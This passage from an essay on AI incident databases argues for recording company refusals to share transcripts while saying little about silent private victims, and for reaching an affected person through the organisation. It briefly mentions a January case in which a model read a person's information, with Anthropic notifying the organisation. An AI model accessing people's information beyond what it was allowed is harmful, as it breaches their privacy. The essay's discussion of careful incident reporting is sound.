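Activists who count killings of women have respected such wishes by removing details or withholding data. A database of AI incidents could go further and treat institutions and individuals differently. If a company refuses to release a transcript, the entry should record the refusal, its date and the reason the company gave. For a private person who hasn't spoken, the entry should note only that there is no public account. This wording loses some information, because it doesn't distinguish people who declined an interview from people nobody asked. But writing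 that a victim "declined to comment" adds another fact about her to the record, and she may have declined to avoid that.

Anthropic says it notified the organisation in the January case, but does not say whether anyone has told the person whose information the model read. An AIID editor can't ask that person for permission without knowing who it is. The organisation could pass on a message, explain what the model had read and offer a way to add an account or correct the entry, without giving the database the person's name.
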